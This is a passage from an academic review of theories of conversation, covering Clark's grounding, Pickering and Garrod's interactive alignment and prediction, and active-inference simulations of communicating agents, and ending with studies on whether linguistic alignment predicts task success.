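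### How the medium changes grounding

A visible workspace makes some kinds of evidence of understanding easier to give. Clark and Brennan extend this point to other media, which differ in eight ways that they call constraints. The table applies their scheme to four media.

| Constraint | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: the partners share the same surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
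| Visibility: they can see each other | yes | no | no | no |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as the sender produces it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order, with nothing unrelated between them | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back over a message | no | no | yes | yes |
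| Revisability: the sender can change a message before the receiver gets it | no | no | partly | yes |

These differences affect how much effort grounding takes. Suppose someone has to describe the 12 tangram figures to a partner. On the telephone, she can't pause for long, because her partner may think she has finished or that something is wrong. But she can start with a rough description, since her partner can say "okay" or ask a question almost at once, and it makes sense to check each figure before going on to the next.

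Checking the figures one at a time by email would take 12 hours if each reply took an hour. A delay before sending matters little, and she can revise in private. She should therefore put all 12 descriptions in one message, make each fuller than she would on the telephone, and try to anticipate misunderstandings. Her partner can reread the message as he works. He won't write back just to say "okay" to each figure, but may send one reply listing the figures he isn't sure about.

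The online tangram game partly fits this account. Directors used fewer words than those in the original experiment, and matchers responded less often. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the shorter descriptions to typing. Typing takes more effort per word, which favours short messages, but the difficulty of changing speakers favours saying more at once. Clark and Brennan's theory has no common unit for comparing these effects, so it can't always predict which will be stronger.

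### What goes on in each person's mind

One objection to Clark's theory is that it describes what pairs achieve without explaining how their minds do it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs set out to provide a process model, in which one person offers a description, either of them may repair, expand or replace it, and they continue until both accept the result. But these are steps in the conversation, visible in a transcript. The model does not specify how a speaker finds the relevant common ground in memory, whether she keeps a separate record for each partner, or how Jane could recognise that Ken's block was in the right place and change her sentence within a third of a second.

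Clark and Krych come closest to answering this objection when they criticise models that treat speaking and listening as separate processes. In the standard models of speaking, a person chooses a message, puts it into words, says it and checks her own speech for errors, but she doesn't monitor the listener. These models therefore can't explain why Jane said "yes" in the middle of a phrase in response to something Ken did. Clark and Krych conclude that a theory of only one side of the process is incomplete and, for many purposes, wrong.

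This is a good argument against leaving the partner out. But a model of Jane's mind could include Ken's actions among the things she perceives and responds to. It would then have to specify how they affect what she says next. Clark's theory doesn't supply such a model, but his experiments provide timings and errors that one should reproduce.

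## Pickering and Garrod's account of interactive alignment

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed a theory of the mental processes that Clark's account does not specify. Psychologists already had detailed models of how a person alone produces or understands a sentence, but their studies of dialogue mostly described people's goals and strategies. Pickering and Garrod wanted to explain dialogue in the same detail, and they thought it must depend on something simpler than tracking what a partner knows.

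On their view, a conversation succeeds when the partners' situation models become similar. In principle, partners could succeed with different models. A player who sees the maze as a set of paths could learn that her partner sees it as a set of shapes, and translate. But she would then have to maintain two models, her own for speaking and his for listening. If both players see the maze the same way, each can use a single model for both.

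Priming brings the models together. Hearing a word activates it in the listener's mind and makes her more likely to use it when she speaks. The same happens with sounds, sentence structures and ways of picturing the topic. This requires people to use the same mental representations for speaking and listening, but they don't have to decide to copy anyone. Pickering and Garrod also claim that alignment at one level promotes alignment at the others, so partners who use similar language will tend to think about the topic in similar ways.

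Alignment can go wrong, as when two people talk about "John" without realising that they mean different Johns. A listener who can't fit an utterance to her own model queries it or rephrases it, and her partner can then do the same. This simple repair doesn't require either of them to work out what the other is thinking. They do that, or openly discuss how they see the topic, mainly when the simple repair fails.

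Pickering and Garrod use the term "implicit common ground" for the information that both partners' situation models contain. It grows because each utterance adds much the same information to both models. Clark's common ground also requires each person to represent what the other knows, which Pickering and Garrod considered too demanding for routine conversation. In *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication*, Pickering and Garrod (2006) add that, on Clark's account, two people could build extensive common ground without converging on the same words or structures. They accept that such a conversation could succeed, but expect it to be "greatly impoverished".

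### An exchange from the maze game

Pickering and Garrod illustrate the theory with one of Garrod and Anderson's recordings. Player A says he is "two along from the bottom one up". B repeats the first part and asks which side he means. A says the left, and adds that he is in "the second box". B replies, "You're in the second box."

B has now twice reused A's words, as we would expect from priming. B's question is also a simple repair, because the description left out which corner to start from. A then says he takes it that they have identical mazes. Pickering and Garrod class this as explicit discussion of the situation models, which they treat as a last resort.

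The players still have a problem. A's box is the second from the left, but only one step from the corner. A counts boxes and calls this "two along", while B counts the links between boxes and calls it "one along". When B restates the position as one along and one up, A agrees, and the mismatch survives. (A's own first description was inconsistent, since "two along" counted boxes and "one up" counted links.)

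Nearly 30 utterances later, B again describes A's position as one along and one up. This time A objects that he is in the second box, not the first. B tries "two along", and A adds that he is also two up, "if you take the first box as being one up". After one more question, B can see where A is.

Most of these turns fit the theory. When a description doesn't match his own picture, each player offers another and shows no sign of reasoning about his partner's beliefs. But the players had been using the same expressions for some time while counting differently, so sharing words had not given them the same model. A finally helped by explaining where to start counting. That looks much like negotiating a definition, which Pickering and Garrod say people seldom do.

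### How pairs settle on a scheme

Across Garrod and Anderson's games, 36.8 per cent of descriptions gave a path to follow and 23.4 per cent gave coordinates. Within any stretch of a game, partners used the same kind of description. If one said "third row two along", the other typically said something like "second row three along". Garrod and Anderson attributed this to output/input coordination, their name for speakers' habit of describing things the way they last had to understand them. Two players who do this can converge on a kind of description without discussing it.

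Players also kept each word to one meaning. Someone who had spoken of "the fourth row", counting rows in order, would call the lowest one "the bottom line", not "the bottom row". Pickering and Garrod took this as evidence that words and interpretations align together. In a commentary, Warren and Rayner pointed out that it also counts against simple priming as an explanation, because the players had just been using the word "row". The situation model seems to have kept them from reusing it. Pickering and Garrod replied that the model takes precedence because it affects almost everything a speaker says, while a word affects only a few later choices. That is plausible, but it means that the model, which priming is supposed to build, also controls the effects of priming.

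Another critic, Healey, noted that players tend to move from paths and shapes to lines and coordinates. If they only copied each other and repaired misunderstandings, there would be no reason for the change to go in one direction. Pickering and Garrod suggest that coordinates are more efficient, but riskier until the players agree on where to start counting. Paths that repeatedly begin at one corner can establish that corner as the starting point. A player who then has to describe an awkward position can try a coordinate, even though his partner has just used a path.

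To introduce a new description scheme, a speaker must override the tendency to align, and young children apparently find this difficult. Pickering and Garrod cite a 1993 study by Garrod and Clark in which seven-year-olds kept to their partner's scheme when they should have introduced a new one. Older children and adults were twice as likely to try a new scheme when they had failed to understand the last description. These results support the view that people align by default and need some skill to do otherwise.

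### Priming between speakers

Maze players might match their partner's scheme on purpose, because they can see that it helps. Speakers have less reason to match grammar, since two structures often express the same thing equally well. In *Syntactic co-ordination in dialogue*, Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000) had pairs of people take turns describing pictures to each other. One member of each pair worked for the experimenters and read from a script, saying, for example, that the cowboy was "offering the banana to the robber" or "offering the robber the banana". The real participant then described a different picture and tended to use the structure the partner had just used.

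When the two pictures called for the same verb, the priming effect was 55 per cent, meaning that people's use of a structure was 55 percentage points higher after hearing it than after hearing the alternative. The effect was much weaker when the verbs differed, as when one speaker said "giving" and the other "handing". Pickering and Garrod explain this by supposing that the mind links each verb to the structures it can take. Hearing "give" in a particular structure activates both the verb and the structure and strengthens the link between them.

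They cite two further experiments that help to separate the effect of repeating grammar from that of repeating words. In one, people were more likely to say "the sheep that's red" after hearing "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red", so a noun with a related meaning was enough to strengthen the effect. In the other, bilingual speakers used more English passives after their partner had used a Spanish passive, so they can't have been repeating the words.

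In *Some notes on priming, alignment, and self-monitoring*, Schiller and de Ruiter (2004) objected that priming is too weak to explain alignment, because it makes a structure only about 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Pickering and Garrod answered that those figures came from people producing sentences on their own. In dialogue, they had found increases of 55 per cent when the verb was repeated and up to 47 per cent when the noun was repeated. But the repeated words accounted for part of both increases, so these figures overstate the effect of hearing the structure alone.

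Priming also depends on whether the listener is being addressed. In another experiment by Branigan and colleagues, two people took turns describing cards to a third, so each overheard the other's descriptions. They still reused each other's structures, but less than people who were talking to each other. Pickering and Garrod suggest that someone who may have to reply keeps her speech production system active while she listens. These were all laboratory tasks, and studies of recorded conversation have produced conflicting evidence about whether people copy each other's sentence structure at all.

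None of this shows that shared grammar leads to shared situation models, since both sentences about the cowboy describe the same scene. Pickering and Garrod also cite an experiment by Michael Schober that concerns the models more directly. The partners faced each other, so one person's left was the other's right. If one said "on the left", meaning her own left, her partner would later describe a similar location as "on the right", also from his own point of view. They used the same frame of reference but opposite words. This is good evidence that ways of picturing a scene can align, evidently without matching words.

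### Matching activity in two brains

Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010), in *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, compared the brain activity of a speaker and listeners. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, to scan a speaker telling a story and later scan listeners as they heard a recording of it. In many brain areas, the listeners' activity resembled the speaker's over time, usually after a delay. In some areas, it preceded the speaker's, as if the listeners were anticipating what came next. The similarity disappeared when people listened to a story in a language they didn't know. Listeners whose activity matched the speaker's more closely, particularly in the areas where it preceded the speaker's, understood the story better.

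The similarity depended on comprehension, so the sound of the voice can't fully explain it. But the listeners heard a recording and couldn't reply, so the two-way priming in Pickering and Garrod's theory could not occur. The speaker and listeners were also following the same events in the same order, which could produce similar brain activity without either influencing how the other thought. Better understanding may have caused the closer match, or attention may have improved both. Two people can also have similar activity in a brain area without representing the same thing there.

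### Schegloff's objection

Emanuel Schegloff, a sociologist whose work on conversation Clark drew on, agreed with Pickering and Garrod that dialogue is the basic form of language use, but complained that they had left out actual interaction. People in conversation have to settle who speaks next and when, make each turn follow from an earlier one, and deal with problems of hearing and understanding. These demands affect what they say and how others take it. Even a delay of two-tenths of a second before a reply can matter. Schegloff also objected that Pickering and Garrod treated correcting oneself and correcting somebody else as the same basic mechanism, when they differ in how people do them and in what they mean socially.

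The objection affects how we should read the evidence for alignment, because counting repeated words doesn't show why speakers repeated them. When B said "You're in the second box", he may have repeated A's words because he had just heard them, or because he wanted A to confirm them. Callers to directory enquiries repeat telephone numbers for the second reason.

Pickering and Garrod accepted that a complete account would have to include such details of how people organise their talk. But they wanted to do more than describe these practices, and eventually to build a computational model of how people produce and understand dialogue. They conceded that the theory was incomplete when they pointed out that the title of their article began with "Toward", but this didn't explain how to add what was missing. The objection applies less to experiments like Branigan's, because a participant describing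 a new picture isn't checking what the partner said about the last one.

In the same reply, *The interactive-alignment model* (2004), Pickering and Garrod still argued that modelling the partner's mind plays a minimal role, but allowed that people do it even when nothing has gone wrong. A boy who runs to tell his mother what happened at school must realise that she doesn't know, and a bilingual speaker must consider which languages a listener understands. They argued that people make such broad decisions only occasionally, and do not recalculate the partner's knowledge for every phrase.

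### Predicting the partner

Pickering and Garrod came to accept that alignment could not explain how people time their replies so well. A listener who waited for the end of a sentence before planning an answer would often reply late. In a 2013 paper, "An Integrated Theory of Language Production and Comprehension", they argued that listeners use their own speech production systems to predict what the other person will say.

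The idea of a forward model comes from theories of movement. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will look and feel. The forward model is the mapping from the command to the predicted result. If the actual result differs from the prediction, she can correct the movement. A speaker can monitor her own words in the same way.

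In *Understanding Dialogue* (2021), Pickering and Garrod say that listeners can predict a speaker's words by simulation. A listener works out what command she would have issued to say what she has heard so far, then uses her forward model to predict what should come next, perhaps adjusting for how the speaker differs from her. Pickering and Garrod distinguish this from prediction by association, which relies on having seen one event follow another before.

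*Mechanisms of alignment* (Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod, 2022) applies the theory to a recorded conversation. A mentions having a class in the evening. B presumably expects to hear which evening, and when A doesn't say, B asks, "On Mondays?" A knows that the class is on Wednesdays, so the question conflicts with what A expected, and A corrects it. B then repeats "Wednesday". Alignment makes such predictions easier, because a listener who pictures the topic as the speaker does can simulate the speaker more accurately. Gandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much A and B predicted and how much they worked out afterwards. The example shows how the theory would explain a conversation, but it does not test the theory.

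### The shared workspace

*Understanding Dialogue* combines prediction and alignment in a larger framework. Pickering and Garrod treat a conversation as a system of two people and a shared workspace, which contains the words, gestures and objects that both are attending to. Each person adds to the workspace, predicts what will appear in it and compares the prediction with what appears. Control is distributed, in that each person influences what the other does next.

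The framework outlines how Jane could interrupt herself to say "yes" when Ken held his Lego block in the right place. She could compare the block's position in the workspace with the one she expected, and she said "yes" to tell him to go ahead. But Pickering and Garrod describe their treatment of moment-by-moment processing as preliminary, so they don't yet have a model that would reproduce her timing.

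Pickering and Garrod also added to their account that people in a dialogue keep track of whether they are aligned. If a listener is confident that she represents something the same way the speaker does, she marks it as shared. She can then say "uh huh", which Pickering and Garrod call a positive commentary, and the speaker can continue. If she suspects a mismatch, she may say "eh?", a negative commentary, and the speaker has to find the problem. In one of Gandolfi and colleagues' examples, Jim is giving his view of the scientific method and Michael says "mhm". Jim can conclude that Michael thinks he understands the view, but not that Michael agrees with it.

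These changes bring the theory much closer to Clark's. In the 2004 version, dialogue was already a joint activity, but alignment came mostly from priming. In the later versions, partners continually check their understanding, and an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" serves much the same purpose as in Clark's acceptance phase. Gandolfi and colleagues also adopt Clark's principle of least collaborative effort.

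The remaining disagreement is about how much each person must represent. For Pickering and Garrod, it is usually enough for each person to have one model of the situation and a record of which parts seem to be shared, without an elaborate set of beliefs about what the other believes. This requires less than a complete second model but more than the implicit common ground in their 2004 account, which people could have without any opinion about whether they shared it.

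Manifestness may also be too weak a condition in some cases. *Understanding Dialogue* defines something as manifest to two people if each is confident that both are attending to it. Suppose that David can also see June looking at the cup of coffee while she watches him in the mirror, but he still doesn't realise that she can see him. Each is confident that both are looking at the cup, so it is manifest, but David may think she means a different cup. Lewis's definition, on which Clark relies, excludes this case because David would also need information that June can see him looking.

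## Active inference accounts of communication

Pickering and Garrod's account of conversation includes prediction. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, prediction also underlies perception, learning and action. An agent can't directly observe the hidden states of the world, such as where a predator is or what a speaker means. It perceives by inferring which states probably caused its observations, such as a rustle or a word. It does this using a generative model, which specifies how probable each state is before any observation and how probable each observation is in each state.

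### Interpreting an utterance

Suppose a matcher in the tangram game has narrowed the choice to two figures, A and B, which she thinks are equally likely. Both look a little like dancers, and the director says "the dancer". The figure he means is the hidden state, and his words are the observation. If she thinks he would call A "the dancer" 80 per cent of the time and B "the dancer" 20 per cent of the time, by Bayes' rule she should be 80 per cent confident that he means A.

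With two figures this is easy, but Bayes' rule requires adding up the probabilities of every state that could have produced the observation, which is impractical when there are very many. In active inference, agents instead adjust their beliefs to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. Write s for the hidden state, o for the observation, P for the probabilities in the generative model and Q for the agent's current beliefs. Then

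F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[log P(o | s)].

The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its prior beliefs. It is the average of log(Q(s)/P(s)), weighted by Q. The second term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observation, also weighted by Q. Free energy is therefore low when the agent's beliefs explain the observation well and stay close to its prior beliefs. The table shows three ways the matcher could respond to "the dancer", with base-2 logarithms so that the units are bits.

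| Her confidence that he means A | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (she ignores him) | 0 | −1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80% (the answer from Bayes' rule) | 0.28 | −0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100% (she jumps to certainty) | 1 | −0.32 | 1.32 |

Free energy is lowest at 80 per cent. Rearranging the formula shows why:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o).

The first term now measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those given by Bayes' rule, and it can't be less than zero. The second, −log P(o), is the surprise of the observation. The matcher gave the phrase "the dancer" a probability of one half, so its surprise is 1 bit, and no belief about the figures could bring her free energy below 1 bit.

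The matcher still needs a way to arrive at the 80 and 20 per cent. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, suggest that people interpret others' actions by working out what state of mind would have led them to do the same thing themselves. The matcher can do this by considering what she would have called each figure. This works if the director sees the figures as she does, but if he is in fact four times as likely to call B "the dancer", she will be 80 per cent confident of the wrong figure.

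### Deciding whether to ask a question

Agents can also reduce free energy by acting, because their actions affect what they observe next. They have to choose before they know what they will observe, so they compare actions by expected free energy:

G(u) = −E[log Q(s | o, u) − log Q(s | u)] − E[log P(o | c)].

Here u is a course of action and c is the agent's preferences. The first average is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. The second measures how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. The lower G is, the more likely the agent is to choose that action. The theory treats preferences as probabilities, as if agents expected to get what they want. Halving an outcome's probability under the preferences lowers its score in the second average by 1 bit, which raises G.

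Suppose the matcher can ask which figure the director means, and is sure of a clear answer. The expected information gain is then the whole of her present uncertainty. At even odds that is 1 bit. At 90 to 10 it is

0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

If nothing else is at stake, she should ask only if the information she expects to gain exceeds the penalty for interrupting. If she prefers not to interrupt, and gives an uninterrupted exchange 1.5 times the probability of an interrupted one, the penalty is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. She asks at even odds, where the answer provides 1 bit, but at 90 to 10 it would provide only about 0.47 bits, so she picks the likelier figure.

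Mistakes usually matter too. If she gives a right choice eight times the probability of a wrong one, a wrong choice is 3 bits worse than a right one. At 90 to 10, asking removes a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, which adds another 0.3 bits to the value of the question. The total is now 0.77 bits, so she asks. This is one way to quantify Clark's grounding criterion, since people need more evidence of understanding when a mistake would be serious.

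In ordinary decision theory, information is worth having only if it might lead to a better choice. A matcher with the same preferences who followed that theory would count only the 0.3 bits and stay silent. In active inference, agents value information for itself and may ask questions whose answers don't affect what they do. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* describes a simulated game, similar to twenty questions, in which the agents chose their questions purely to gain information. One agent began unsure what shapes a scene contained and where they were. After a series of questions, its beliefs matched the scene, and it could answer questions about it correctly.

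### Two birds with the same song

When two people interpret each other, each person's model of the world seems to need a model of the other, which includes a model of the first, and so on without end. Friston and Frith argue that this regress disappears if both people have the same model and use it for their own behaviour and their partner's.

They illustrated this with two simulated songbirds. In each bird's model, a slow process switched a faster one on and off, and the faster one set the pitch and volume of the chirps. Both processes were chaotic, so birds that started with slightly different expectations would soon sing different songs. The birds took turns, singing for two seconds and listening for two. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their songs were unrelated. Within earshot, the listener's expectations came to match the singer's almost at once. When the listener's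 turn came, it continued the song from where its partner had stopped.

Friston and Frith fixed the turns in advance, and their simulated birds needed them. A bird that paid full attention to its own voice sang badly, because it heard each note slightly late and treated the delay as an error. It sang properly once the researchers reduced the weight it gave to what it heard. The simulation does not cover someone like Jane in the Lego experiment, who watched Ken's hands while talking to him.

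Each bird inferred the state of the song, regardless of which one was singing, and neither needed to represent the other. Partners don't always contribute equally, though. Friston and Frith expect that when one person teaches another, the learner's ideas will change more. They write that Frith's concept of free energy changed a lot through their conversations, while Friston's changed a little.

### Expecting others to be similar

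People who have just met can't check that they have the same model. In *A World unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) propose that people expect to share one from the start, because evolution has given humans a prior belief that their own mental states are aligned with other people's. Active inference treats preferences as a kind of expectation, so this belief also motivates people to favour actions that produce evidence of alignment, mainly communication. The belief tends to be self-fulfilling, because people who expect to be alike talk to each other and become more alike.

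Some of the evidence comes from infants, who begin pointing things out to adults at around their first birthday. In a 2004 study, Liszkowski and colleagues found that 12-month-olds were dissatisfied when an adult did not look back and forth between them and the object or share their emotion. Infants whose adult was unresponsive also pointed less as the trials went on. Vasil and colleagues suggest that the infants first tried to correct the mismatch, then learned that this adult would not provide evidence of alignment. The results fit that explanation, but a child who only wanted a reaction might also point less over time.

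Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, accept active inference but reject the idea that communication is for aligning mental states. Two people moving a couch have to lift it together, but then one walks forwards and the other backwards. Vasil and colleagues could reply that the two align on a plan that includes both roles. But if one of them says "go forward, not backward", he wants the other to do something different from what he is doing. Commands are also a problem for the alignment view. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes won't be satisfied if he comes to want them tied but doesn't tie them.

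Tison and Poirier also object that a general wish for alignment can't explain what people choose to say. While two people are cooking, "it will rain tomorrow" is easy to understand and would give them another shared belief, but a cook who needs flour wants to know where it is. Vasil and colleagues say that mental states need only become similar enough to be usable, but they don't explain how similar that is. For Tison and Poirier, the similarity needed depends on the goals of the joint activity, and communication is a way of guiding that activity.

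Expected free energy can include such goals, because the cooks can prefer outcomes in which they finish the meal. Once the model includes those preferences, however, the prior for alignment adds little to the explanation of the flour example. The prior might be more useful for explaining why people chat when they have nothing to get done.

### Three lookouts

In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that, unlike the birds, whose song was not about anything, had something to report. Three lookouts sit back to back while a visitor stands still or circles around them. The visitor can be in any of nine positions, at one of two distances, and is either a friend or a foe. Each lookout sees about a third of the horizon and can look to either side. It can tell a friend from a foe only at the shorter distance. It can't see motion, so it has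 to infer it from the visitor's successive positions.

At every step, each lookout broadcasts its beliefs about the visitor's position, distance and friendliness on separate channels, but not its beliefs about where it is looking. Each signal carries the whole probability distribution, so the others receive the lookout's confidence as well as its best guess, and an uncertain lookout has little influence. A lookout does not hear its own signal, since that would count its belief twice, although the belief could still come back through another lookout. The lookouts all look and broadcast at the same time, so each signal is a prediction based on what the sender saw one step earlier.

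In one run, the visitor circled clockwise for eight steps. Without communication, the third lookout was unsure of the visitor's position until it saw the visitor at step five. With communication, it was sure by step three because of the first lookout's reports, and it could look in the right direction in advance. Sharing beliefs did not always help. The first lookout, which had seen the visitor from the start, had slightly higher free energy at step three when it could hear the others. Friston and colleagues suggest that the other lookouts distracted it.

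The researchers had given these lookouts a common code. They then added a "child" that saw and heard the same things as one of the lookouts, its "parent", but did not know what any signal meant. It learned roughly by counting how often each signal went with each state. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of the nine signals that could go with position two. If it hears the fourth signal eight times while it is sure that the visitor is there, that signal's share of the counts rises from 1/9 to 9/17, or from 11 to 53 per cent. After 32 episodes of 16 steps each, the child had learned nearly all of the code, and it replaced its parent. The researchers repeated the process until children had replaced all three original lookouts, and the code was almost unchanged.

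Three lookouts that started with random codes also developed a shared code. After about 128 episodes, their signals for position were nearly identical. By the end of the run, at 512 episodes, every position had its own signal except for two neighbouring positions, which shared one. The code was different from the first group's, so members of the two groups could not have understood each other. The learning procedure partly explains this result, because it favours codes in which each signal goes with one state. Friston and colleagues say that it is guaranteed to select precise mappings. But the procedure did not specify which signal should go with which position, and the lookouts still settled on the same pairings.

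Hearing the others also helped a lookout learn to interpret what it saw. The researchers gave one lookout the common code but no knowledge of how the hidden states affect what it sees. It learned this in about 64 episodes when it could hear the other two, but had still not become skilled after 512 episodes when it couldn't.

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems on similar lines in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from the AI company VERSES that sets out a plan for about a decade of research. They envisage networks of people and machines that share beliefs, with some parts of every agent's world model serving as common ground. They also call for a common modelling language and communication protocol, which would give machines a shared code by design.

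### Convention, alignment and grounding as inference

Active inference can describe all three of the other accounts in its own terms. A convention is a mapping from states to signals that everyone in a community has learned. Vasil and colleagues compare an established expression to a path worn across a park, which a newcomer can follow without working out where to walk. This resembles Lewis's account of precedent, except that people who follow his conventions also expect each other to conform. The lookouts have no beliefs about each other, and in that respect they are closer to the agents in Skyrms's models.

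Alignment is the convergence of two agents' beliefs or models. Friston and Frith note that their duet resembles interactive alignment, but the birds converge differently from people who prime each other. The listening bird works out where the song has got to and sings what should come next, so it is not especially likely to repeat what it has heard. This fits B's question "On Mondays?", which followed from what A had just said, better than it fits the reuse of sentence structures. Someone who hears several passives might come to expect more and so produce them, but neither the birds nor the lookouts have a grammar, so this cannot be tested with them.

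Grounding is action that reduces uncertainty about what a partner means or has understood. The matcher's question is a simple case, and "uh huh" is an observation that lets a speaker infer that the listener is following. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* treats two agents' synchronised beliefs as common ground in Clark and Brennan's sense, but this leaves out part of what Clark means by the term. In the mirror example, June and David had matching beliefs about the cup of coffee, but the cup wasn't common ground because David was wrong about what June knew. To represent this, June's model would need a hidden state for what David believes about her, which the bird and lookout models don't include.

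### Is similarity an assumption?

Friston and Frith acknowledge that their simulation worked only because both birds had the same generative model. A theory of communication that begins with identical models leaves out much of what people have to achieve when they talk. They reply that agents can acquire a shared model, and in a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, they simulated birds whose models became more alike as the birds sang to each other.

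The lookouts show that agents can learn a code too, but all of them already divided the surroundings into the same nine positions and had the same rules for how a visitor moves. The maze players' trouble with "row" was different, because a player can't learn that a word refers to a vertical line if his model has no such lines. Friston and colleagues say that agents with different frames of reference should in principle be able to share beliefs, but they did not simulate this, and how agents could do so without a shared model remains an open question.

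Similar beliefs can also be wrong. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, a 2026 paper on delusions that two people share, points out that neither the duet nor the lookout simulation covers such cases. The paper models what happens when a partner's influence outweighs a person's own sensory evidence and prior expectations.

### Could any result count against it?

Friston and colleagues apply the free energy principle to any system that tends to return to a characteristic set of states and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The VERSES white paper extends the approach to everything "from rocks to rockstars". It is hard to think of anything people could do in conversation that would conflict with a principle this general. Even when a group performs badly, we can say that each member has minimised its own free energy but the group has settled on a worse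 joint result than it could have reached.

Supporters can reply that the principle is a mathematical framework, and that only the models people build with it can be tested. Friston and colleagues make this distinction, and suggest comparing their models with recordings of brain activity and with the alarm calls of birds such as Japanese tits.

Active inference is hard to test with clarifying questions because any choice will fit if we are free to pick the matcher's preferences afterwards. We can say that she strongly dislikes mistakes if she asks at odds of 90 to 10, or that she hates to interrupt if she stays silent at even odds. An experimenter could instead charge people for questions and mistakes, estimate their preferences from one set of choices, and use those estimates to predict another set. If active inference is right, people should sometimes pay for answers that would not improve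 their decisions enough to justify the price.

Hawkins and colleagues tested their model of conventions in roughly this way, by comparing its predictions with those of two rival models. But their simulated agents used Bayes' rule, not expected free energy. The duet and lookout simulations have not been tested comparably against human conversations.

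## Does becoming more alike help pairs succeed at a task?

If Pickering and Garrod are right that matching language helps align partners' situation models, pairs whose language becomes more alike should tend to do better at joint tasks.

The interpersonal synergy view predicts that success depends more on how well the partners' contributions fit together, as they must when two people move a couch, than on how similar the partners become. Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, apply this idea to conversation, where one person asks a question and the other answers it, or a customer gives an order and a waiter takes it. Partners can also develop their own routines, such as one person reporting what she saw and the other making the decision. An observer who listened to only one partner would miss this complementarity. On the synergy view, pairs with better-developed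 routines should do better.

The two predictions overlap because people who answer each other's questions also repeat some of each other's words. So a result favours one view only if the researchers measured something that the other view doesn't predict.

### Slow adaptation in the Map Task

In *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, Reitter and Moore (2007) tested the prediction that alignment helps pairs succeed. They used 128 recorded conversations from the Map Task, in which two people have slightly different maps of the same imaginary landscape. One describes a route on her map, and the other tries to draw it on his. The larger the area between the original route and the drawn one, the worse the pair did.

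Reitter and Moore counted how often the speakers repeated words, phrases and grammatical rules. They trained a program to predict each pair's score and tested it on conversations it had not seen. Repetition and the length of the conversation together explained about 17 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 9 per cent for length alone. When the program used only the first five minutes, its predictions still explained 14 per cent.

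Reitter and Moore next separated two ways in which grammar might carry over. The first, short-term priming, fades within seconds, and they measured its strength by how steeply the chance of repetition fell over 15 seconds. The conversations showed clear priming, but it was no stronger in the successful ones.

Slower adaptation lasts for minutes. To measure it, the researchers checked whether structures from the first half of a conversation recurred in the second half, leaving out ten seconds in the middle. For comparison, they did the same with halves taken from different conversations. Pairs who showed more of this slower adaptation drew more accurate routes. In *Alignment and task success in spoken dialogue* (2014), Reitter and Moore again found that structural alignment correlated with task success.

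These results support Pickering and Garrod's prediction but not their usual explanation for it, which is quick, automatic priming. Reitter and Moore point out that speakers in the Map Task need to mention landmarks regularly, but not every few seconds, so priming that fades so quickly could do little to align how they picture the map. Slow adaptation may be closer to learning than to priming.

The task gave pairs no explicit sign of whether they were on the right route, so success probably didn't cause the adaptation. But attentive partners might adapt more and also draw better routes. Reitter and Moore also counted speakers' repetitions of their own structures, so the scores don't isolate what one partner picked up from the other. Adaptation rose again in some of the least successful conversations. Reitter and Moore suggest that these pairs may have noticed a problem and tried to change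 strategy, or that they had aligned too much and taken too few risks.

### Two ways to score the same conversation

In Bahrami and colleagues' perceptual task, partners who disagree about which display held the odd patch have to decide whose answer to trust. This is hard if one says "I am almost sure" and the other says "I think", because neither phrase is clearly stronger. *Coming to terms*, a 2012 study of the task, found that partners benefited from settling on a shared way of expressing confidence, according to Fusaroli and Tylén. Matching each other's language indiscriminately could do harm, perhaps because a partner who echoes "I'm not sure" when she is fairly sure hides information the pair needs.

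Fusaroli and Tylén reanalysed the same recordings to compare alignment with synergy. In the recordings, 16 pairs of Danish speakers made 1,472 joint decisions. The researchers divided each pair's sensitivity to the odd patch by that of its better member, so a score above 1 meant the pair gained from working together.

They scored the conversations by recurrence analysis, a method for finding repeated sequences. Imagine writing a transcript along the top of a grid and again down the side, and putting a dot wherever the two match. A single repeated item gives an isolated dot, while a repeated sequence gives a diagonal line. Fusaroli and Tylén compared the text three letters at a time and counted only exact matches. They used two measures. One was the average length of the diagonal lines. The other was the entropy of their lengths,

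ENTR = −Σ p(l) ln p(l),

where p(l) is the proportion of lines that have length l. Suppose one conversation has four repeated sequences, each four items long, and another has sequences of two, two, four and eight. The average length is four in both. But the entropy is 0 in the first and about 1.04 in the second, where the partners reuse material in more varied ways.

To score alignment, Fusaroli and Tylén put one partner's words along one side of the grid and the other partner's words along the other side, so every line was something that one partner had said and the other had repeated. To score synergy, they put the whole conversation along both sides and ignored who was speaking. This can pick up sequences that cross from one speaker to the other. In one late decision, A said "down the left corner" and B said "yes". In the next, B said "up in the left corner" and A said "yes". The partners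 had swapped roles, but the sequence of a location followed by agreement was the same. As a control, they also compared one partner's words with that partner's own words.

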